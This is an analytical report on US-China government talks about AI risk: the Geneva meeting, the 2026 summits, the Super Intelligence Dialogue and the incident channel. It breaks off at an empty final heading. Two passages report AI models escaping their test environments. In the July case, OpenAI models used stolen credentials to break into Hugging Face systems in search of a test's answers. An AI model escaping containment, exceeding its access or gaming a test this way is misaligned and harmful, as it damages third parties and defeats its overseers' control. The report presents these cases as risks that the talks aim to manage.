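# Are US-China talks on AI risk substantive, or do they serve other strategic aims?

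## What are the talks about, and what would make them substantive?

The United States and China account for most of the world's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about its dangers. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced a channel for consulting on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials held one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their 2026 summits. In September their governments announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, an official exchange on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The governments also promised an incident channel, through which each would warn the other of a serious AI incident.

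During the talks, the two countries have competed to lead in AI, and the United States has limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Some observers think the talks lower real risks. Others suspect that each government uses them for other aims, such as looser chip rules or better standing in the world.

### Who is talking, and what they can promise

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. In official talks (Track 1), government representatives speak for their states. Unofficial talks bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, either on their own (Track 2) or with serving officials who attend in a private capacity (Track 1.5). Multilateral forums, where many states meet at once, are mostly official too. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a guide from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, counts most negotiations at the United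 Nations as Track 1.

Only governments can commit a state, and they often commit it to less than the word "agreement" suggests. Treaties create legal obligations, but most of what leaders announce after a summit does not. The U.S. government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a paper for the UN's International Law Commission, explains that the president can enter into non-binding instruments without the approval of Congress, and that American drafters avoid the word "agree" in them. Press releases use the word more loosely. When the White House announced in September that the two countries had "agreed to establish" an incident channel, it was reporting a political promise. Such promises don't change the law, but they can create moral and political incentives to comply, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* points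 out, and they are sometimes a first step toward binding agreements.

The same is true of talks that include more countries. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a 2023 summit in Britain (*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). The declaration expresses a shared concern but doesn't commit either government to any specific action.

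Unofficial dialogue cannot commit anyone, which leaves participants free to try out proposals that a serving official could not voice. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part in it, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what comes out. They can adopt an idea or ignore it. According to USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, such meetings work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process, for instance when participants brief their governments afterwards. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that these meetings are valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments.

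### The dangers under discussion

Most of the conversation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier is itself a matter for negotiation. Before the first meeting under Trump, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

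Officials most readily mention the danger of misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In the spring of 2026, frontier models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). A paper from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, mentions the possibility that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory.

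Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without a malicious user. A limited case occurred in September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington. A model at OpenAI, another leading American company, broke out of its secure testing environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, discusses that episode alongside the state dinner Trump gave for Xi the same week.

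Another risk is military accident or escalation. Suppose an AI agent malfunctions and damages a Chinese port's computers during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese commanders would have to decide quickly whether the damage came from a fault or was the start of an attack. Chinese experts raise this kind of case themselves. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua scholar warns that the other side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack.

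Three more terms come from the competition between the two countries, and they keep surfacing in the safety talks.

- Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell listed technology abroad. Here they are mainly US limits on advanced AI chips for China, though in June 2026 the US government briefly applied one to an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public, so that anyone can run and alter it. Almost all Chinese models are of this kind. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note the difficulty: users can change such a model without the developer's knowledge, and the developer's safeguards may not survive.
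- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies the other's abilities. American critics accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models.

### Motive and effect

A government can join talks for strategic reasons and still get substantive results, so calling the US-China talks "strategic," as critics often do, does not settle whether they are substantive.

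A government can reduce a risk while acting in its own interest. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations, not out of goodwill. Something similar may hold for AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes former US officials who favour the talks partly because they offer Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. An American who attends for that reason may still learn how Chinese laboratories test for dangerous abilities, and has a reason to attend again. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) concludes from earlier US-China mechanisms that dialogues last when they are regular and narrow and when both sides see "practical or strategic value" in them. This suggests that strategic value can help sustain a substantive dialogue.

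Talks can also achieve nothing even when a government is sincere. The American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss the most extreme risks in technical detail, but the meeting produced no meaningful progress. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

The governments' motives help predict what happens after the talks. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, lists reasons why both sides might "want to talk but do nothing": to add an achievement to a thin summit document, to look like a responsible power, or to stall binding rules. Holding the meeting is enough to achieve all of these aims. But a government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its banks gains nothing from a meeting unless somebody behaves differently afterwards.

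### Six tests of substance

Nobody can observe an accident that the talks prevented, so the tests below are based on features that would make the talks likely to have an effect. They do not cover motive.

1. Does each side send people who know the subject? In Geneva, by MacCarthy and Schonander's account, a US team of technical experts faced a Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion veered into politics and trade. Delegations that pair senior officials with specialists in AI count in favour of substance. So many generalists that nobody can discuss a test result counts against it, as does a team of specialists who have no authority to decide anything.

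2. Are the commitments specific? In September both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in wording that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from each. Almost any meeting would keep that promise. A specific commitment would state which incidents call for a warning, who gives it and how soon. Shared definitions count in favour too. Shared vocabulary alone does not: when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", Kimmel observes, the phrase may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

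3. Do they cost the party that makes them anything? In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already favoured this restraint for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A pledge of that sort scores low here. The price need not be high, however. A government that tells its rival about an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies has paid something.

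4. Can they be checked? In 2015 the two governments pledged not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Outsiders cannot see intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge it. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. Commitments to visible acts do better, and so do methods of verification (the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement). Siddiqui, McGurk and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, think research on verification may itself be a suitable subject for rivals to work on together.

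5. Does anything follow the meeting? After Geneva more than two years passed without an official conversation on AI, a gap that a commentary from Tsinghua CISS calls remarkable.

Signs that the talks are substantive include the same specialists meeting again, or a laboratory or ministry changing how it tests models. A mechanism that exists only on paper is evidence against them. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, for example, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart over a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In Hass's experience of unofficial dialogue, several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before one makes progress. One unproductive session is therefore only weak evidence that the talks lack substance, though two years of silence is stronger evidence.

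6. Is the subject kept apart from trade and chip bargaining? If one government can sell its safety measures for chips, it has a reason to hold them back until the price is right, and any quarrel over trade can stop the safety work. By Singer's account the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted export controls lifted. Separate agendas count in favour of substance, and an offer of safety in return for chips counts against it. The US proposal for an incident channel left chip controls out, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported, although Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, also handle trade.

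The tests matter more in some cases than in others. If American and Chinese specialists exchange a method for testing models, the exchange could reduce a risk even though it may require little sacrifice and no inspection, since each side can try the method at home. But a rival has little reason to rely on a promise of restraint unless the promise requires some sacrifice and the rival can check that it is kept.

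### Three views of the talks

Some people in both countries see the talks as a tool for extracting concessions. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, supports talking but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes that China suspects American safety rhetoric is meant to lock it in second place.

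Others regard the talks as a modest but real way to reduce risk. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining, and the Tsinghua scholar in AI Safety in China likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate the chance of productive dialogue on 12 possible topics. The seven former US officials among them gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The six participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the more pessimistic group has taken part in official negotiations with China.

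The remaining view is that the talks are ceremony that both leaders find useful. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called the September summit "pageantry and procrastination", and Prescott thinks Trump and Xi chose ceremony over action. Bresnick comes close to this view. He saw little progress on AI and thinks the best available outcome is that each government comes to understand the other's position. A real warning sent through the incident channel would be strong evidence against the ceremonial view, while another summit that only repeated the promise to exchange views would support it.

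## What have the official talks produced so far?

By early December 2026, the two governments had held one official meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in 2024, discussed AI once during a round of trade talks, in New York in September 2026, and issued a series of announcements from three summits. The most important announcements concern the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel, and the public text on each is only a sentence or two long. Both governments had said the dialogue would meet in November, but neither appears to have reported that it did, or that the channel is in use.

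The US and Chinese governments mostly publish separate readouts of their meetings, and each leaves out what it prefers not to mention. Points that appear in both readouts are safer to rely on than points that appear in only one, but a government may omit a point for many reasons, and the omission doesn't show that the other government made it up.

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi committed their governments to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Chinese and American officials had spent months preparing for the talks, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The talks took place behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

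Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team of technical experts. MacCarthy and Schonander describe their Chinese counterparts as political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese readout came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, an office of diplomats, which fits that description.

Washington called the meeting "candid and constructive", and Beijing described it as an in-depth, professional and constructive exchange (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Beijing added that both sides recognised the risks of AI as well as its opportunities.

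Each government also used its readout to report its own complaint. Adrienne Watson, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council, said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. Besides the chip controls, Biden had by then signed an order restricting American investment in China's AI industry.

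Besides raising objections, the Chinese delegates asked Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology transfers, China-US Focus reported, and proposed that the two countries consider joint AI research and development. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views.

### Why no second round followed

Neither government seems to have explained publicly why there was no follow-up to the Geneva meeting. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, said in June 2024 that Washington was interested in continuing the talks. One possible subject was how each country aligns its frontier models with human values, or gets them to act as people intend.

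The most likely explanation is that each government wanted something the other would not give. Washington limits chip sales to China because the chips have military uses, and the same concern was a reason to avoid joint development projects. A month after Geneva, China-US Focus predicted that American officials would not change their position on either. The Americans offered a technical exchange, which a delegation of diplomats could hardly conduct. The meeting also left no decisions to carry out and no text to complete, so officials had no task that required them to meet again.

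The American election explains only part of the gap. Trump took office in January 2025, eight months after the Geneva talks, so the change of government cannot explain why officials held no second session in 2024. Biden and Xi returned to AI that November in their statement on nuclear weapons, but it did not revive the Geneva talks.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of interest to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found software flaws and said it would not release the model to the public. On 14 May, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese delegations discussed AI at Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing.

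Bessent gave the first account of the discussion in a television interview. He said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's (2026) Reuters report, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Five days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

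These statements overlap only in part. Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, while Guo confirmed only that the governments would talk. In treaty practice, a protocol is usually a formal text attached to an agreement. Neither government appears to have published one, and Bessent may have used the word loosely. By September, the two governments' announcements on AI no longer mentioned a protocol or non-state actors. Officials may have folded the subject into the broader dialogue, but keeping powerful models away from such groups was the clearest purpose anyone had given for the talks.

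Chip exports were an issue around the Beijing summit, as they had been around the Geneva talks. During the summit, Reuters reported that the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia, whose chief executive had come to Beijing for the event. Bessent said he knew nothing of the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. These events don't show that Washington traded chips for a dialogue, but outsiders have difficulty separating the two subjects when the leaders take them up in the same week.

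Little happened in public over the summer. Trump signed an executive order on how AI companies should work with the government to manage the risks of their models, which MacCarthy and Schonander thought gave American negotiators something to offer in the talks. They also passed on a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee (the Communist Party's top body), to the first meeting. On 7 September, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports of AI talks in the coming weeks. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication, according to the state news agency Xinhua (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

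### New York, 20 September

The talks began on a Sunday at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent and He Lifeng led the two sides, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, joined them. They met to prepare possible agreements on trade, AI and other matters before Xi's visit to Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Press reports of the meeting name no AI specialist from either country.

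China Daily published Xinhua's report as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Despite that headline, the article is about trade until its last sentence, which says that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Bessent was more forthcoming, calling the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel.

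Four days later a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI. This seems to overlook the Geneva talks, which both governments attended and which the press at the time also called the first. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives a fuller wording that probably explains the discrepancy, calling it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", the series of trade rounds that He and Bessent lead.

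The Chinese text also doesn't make clear whether He's and Bessent's governments have put them in charge of AI. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a reprint from the state broadcaster CCTV, calls them the "leads" of their respective sides, but that could refer only to the trade talks, which they were already known to lead.

Responsibility for the AI talks moved from White House, State Department and foreign ministry officials in 2024 to economic officials in 2026, and China's commerce ministry said that follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism. The vice premier and treasury secretary who now handle AI meet often and have the authority to make decisions that the Geneva delegates lacked. But they also handle tariffs and investment in the same sessions, so the AI talks are poorly separated from trade bargaining.

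The trade round also left little time for AI. People's Daily Online's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) records that it ran from 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. Besides AI, the teams worked on reciprocal tariff cuts, two new boards for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. People involved on the Chinese side later said time had been very short and the two countries planned to take up specific AI questions in November. Their remarks appeared in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reprinted from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media.

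### The Washington summit and its two readouts

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. Xinhua published a short Chinese account, in English, the next day.

The fact sheet's main passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is three sentences long. It says that the two countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and that they had also agreed to establish a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same points in nearly the same order, which is good evidence that both governments accepted them.

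The differences are small, but some of them matter.

- The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. In Xinhua's report they had "agreed to establish" it. For the channel, both used the weaker wording.
- The White House promised the next exchange "by November", which would allow an earlier date. Xinhua put the next round "in November".
- The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua reported no such agreement and used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

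Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange or round, which implies that one had already taken place, probably the conversation in New York. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry, which had published China's account of the earlier Geneva talks, for the date of the dialogue's first meeting and the rank of those attending. Mao Ning did not correct the word "first" or give a date, and referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

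The two governments can be precise, but their fact sheet is vaguer about AI than about trade. China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, and the two sides reached consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. An official could check either figure against customs data. The AI passage contains nothing comparable. As Berkowitz observed, it leaves unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

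The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could help with AI too, since commanders who can reach each other are more likely to recognise a malfunction before treating it as an attack. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

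Two days after the fact sheet, Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI and other frameworks, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He also called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. The White House did not mention the UN in its sentences on the dialogue. Guo presented the dialogue as part of building a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", wording the White House had used in its fact sheet to describe the relationship as a whole.

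### What "super intelligence" means

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake". He has said that all US government documents will instead use "super intelligence", which he considers "much more accurate". The change is awkward for a dialogue about risk because researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The administration uses the term for AI in general, including models that companies already sell.

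The definition of "SI" matters because the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents". Under the researchers' definition, there may be no such incident to report for years, while the administration's could include a faulty customer service program. Xinhua's phrase, "AI-related incidents", is at least as broad as the administration's. The two governments presumably mean something in between, such as a frontier model that escapes its test environment, but no public text defines which incidents count.

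The leaders do not seem to have agreed on a definition of superintelligence since. When they discussed the subject at Shenzhen in November, Trump said they shared a strong interest in it but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief summary from a news aggregator. Their officials would have to draft one, and nothing public shows that they have started.

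### Plans for the November round

In the weeks after the Washington summit, each country gave some idea of what a useful round of talks might contain. Yuyuan Tantian, which had interviewed people on both sides of the exchange, gave the more detailed account and described three directions for November. The first was a shared classification of risks that defines which situations count as major and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for the incident channel, covering which events each government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one fails to report. The third was to place AI in a wider framework of exchanges in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

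The second item, a penalty for failing to report, would make reporting through the channel mandatory rather than voluntary, and no American official appears to have proposed anything so strict. However, Yuyuan Tantian does not speak for the Chinese government, and it did not name the people close to the negotiations. Its article is evidence that someone on the Chinese side had thought about the practical questions, but it does not commit Beijing to the answers.

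Bessent gave the American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, and that its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He went further than the September fact sheet by saying he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they ensure people keep the final say. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried Reuters' report of the speech.

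Exchanging testing methods is the most useful public proposal from either government for these talks, because it could work without inspections. But Bessent described it only as an expectation, and Reuters' report mentions no agency, laboratory or date. Beijing had not publicly said it expected the same. The incident channel is the only item clearly in both countries' plans, because Bessent left out a shared classification of risks and Yuyuan Tantian's list does not include testing methods.

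He also cautioned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent travelled with the American delegation. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had taken steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

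The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout includes nothing about the dialogue, the incident channel, testing methods or military decisions.

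In the readout, AI appears in a sentence about what Xi said the two countries "should" do. The readout presents some other points as joint results, such as the action plan for their relationship that the two sides "agreed" to draw up. It presents others as fields in which, according to Xi, cooperation had already brought positive results, namely counternarcotics, the repatriation of illegal immigrants, and telecommunications and online fraud. The remarks it attributes to Trump are about Taiwan and the general state of relations, not AI.

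Bessent gave a different account the next day. In a CNBC interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted an agreement on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use the technology. He first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower category.

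The Chinese readout does not necessarily contradict the American treasury secretary. Its general statement that AI must remain under human control is compatible with a rule about military decisions, and Xi may well have agreed to such a rule at the meeting. Chinese officials may also have preferred to publish the broader principle. But the Chinese text gives no indication that Beijing accepted any military commitment. Until Chinese officials confirm the agreement, the best description is that the treasury secretary reports one and China's published account supports only its general theme.

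BigGo Finance reported that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump had been reluctant two months earlier, so the phrase suggests that he had softened. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks, as Reuters reported them, list these guardrails, and the Chinese text does not contain the phrase. The agreement Bessent described may be one of them, or the only one.

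### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as due and noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel. As of 5 December, there appears to be no public record of a separate round, its attendees or its results.

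The governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the round. In September, The Korea Times read the White House's promise as an apparent reference to the leaders' November meeting, and Bessent's statement that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue is consistent with that reading. If so, the round met its deadline but accomplished little of what people on either side had described. Its public results were Bessent's account of a military understanding and one sentence from Xi. By Trump's account, the leaders did not discuss definitions.

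Officials may also have met quietly, but both governments have tended to publicize their talks quickly. Both published readouts of the Geneva talks within a day, and Xinhua reported the AI conversation in New York by the following morning. Both had also publicly promised the November round and would have had reason to announce that they had kept their word. A delay is at least as likely, perhaps because the officials who handle AI were busy with trade. The new chip restrictions might have contributed, but no official has publicly linked them to the dialogue.

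Officials had less than ten weeks after the Washington summit to organise a new kind of meeting, so a missed month would not by itself prove that the talks lack substance. The lack of any announcement is more worrying, because a government that had postponed the round for practical reasons could easily have given a new date.

Trump and Xi should have another chance in mid-December, when they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters lists the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting, and Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". Neither government appears to have announced plans to discuss AI there.

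| What officials announced | Public text | Carried out by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Woodside, November 2023) | Separate readouts of the Geneva meeting | One meeting, on 14 May 2024, with no second round |
| Protocol on non-state actors (Beijing, May 2026) | Bessent's remarks only | No published protocol |
| Dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026), later the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | A statement of purpose and a date for the next round, from each government | One conversation within trade talks, in New York on 20 September; no report of a separate November round |
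| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | One sentence from each government | No report that it is operating |
| Exchange of testing methods (Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026) | Bessent's speech only | No report of an exchange |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent's interview; a general sentence from Xi on human control | No joint text and no reported steps |

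## What does Washington want from the talks?

On 26 September 2026, the day after the White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI. He likened fears about AI to climate change and other supposed "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Earlier that week he had told the United Nations that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Yet his administration had been pursuing talks with China on AI risk since May.

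American officials cite both the dangers of frontier models and the American lead over China as reasons for the talks. Bessent, who runs the talks for Washington, often gives both reasons in the same interview.

### Mythos, the banks and the July break-in

Claude Mythos made AI risk a problem for the Treasury. After Anthropic showed that the model could find serious software flaws, banks and other companies had to repair their networks urgently. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Wall Street's biggest banks, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. By mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to patch their systems and planned to do the same with regional and community banks, Lawder reported. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google's and OpenAI's next models, so one round of repairs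 would not be enough.

The most likely reason Washington needed to talk to Beijing is that Chinese companies are not far behind and publish most of their models. Washington could restrict Mythos by dealing with Anthropic alone, but if a Chinese company released an open-weight model as good at hacking, criminals could run it themselves, and American limits on American models would no longer keep that ability from them. Bessent has not made this argument in public, but it fits what he said before the New York meeting in September, when he expected the discussions to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*).

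Non-state actors remained on the American agenda through the summer. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, says that Bessent raised the subject again in late August at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina. It also cites a Reuters report that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. American officials had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

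In July an accident gave Washington another reason for the talks. During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it with its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). For several days, Hugging Face knew it was under attack but didn't know that the attack came from a runaway test. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent those days preparing a response to what looked like an American attack. An incident channel could shorten that period, but only if the company responsible has worked out what happened and told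 its government.

### Talking from in front

Bessent also explained the talks in terms of competition with China. In May he told CNBC (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026) that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was in the lead, and that he doubted they would be talking if China were as far ahead. According to Lawder, he also said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world", so the talks were meant to set standards as well as prevent attacks.

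In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to a news report on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026). *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his warning that same month. By October he was telling Axios that the United States must not lose its lead because it would lose leverage in negotiations with China, as International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported.

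The history of the talks gives this theory little support. A lead may make Beijing more willing to attend, but the United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the diplomats China sent to Geneva complained about export controls instead of discussing risk.

American officials also disagree about the size of the lead. In April Bessent put it at three to six months. That month the China scholar Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". In July Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) described them as almost on par with Western models, and in September Trump said that America led "by a lot". If Bessent's April figure was right, and he really thinks that American leverage rests on the lead, then he would see even a short pause by American companies as a significant loss of leverage.

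### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September, less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng in New York, Bessent rejected a pause. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

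He argues that China would not pause, and that it would take the lead if the United States paused alone. That is a reason for Washington not to pause alone, but not a reason to reject a pause that both countries made and could check, unless China would refuse that too. One purpose of official talks could be to find out whether it would. The Center for American Progress thought Bessent's remark might mean that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, but conceded that it might also mean nothing would.

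Some evidence supports the premise about China. Curi and Caputo reported that in the week before the New York meeting, China's foreign ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". A government that wanted a mutual slowdown would probably have welcomed those calls, or at least asked what they involved.

Others doubt that China is running the same race. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. He said they want AI as a general-purpose technology that raises productivity in factories, hospitals and government offices. If so, they might have less to lose from a limit on the most capable models than Bessent assumes. The author Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race,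 With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calling the belief that China would keep racing while America slowed down "complete BS".

Distillation also complicates the argument. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil American closed models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If Chinese companies depend on copying, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that distillation improves a model only up to a point and doesn't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese laboratories also innovate. The effect of an American pause on China is therefore hard to predict. Bessent's premise may well be true, but he stated it more confidently than the evidence allows, and no official has said that Washington ever put the question to Beijing.

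### Whether the statements fit together

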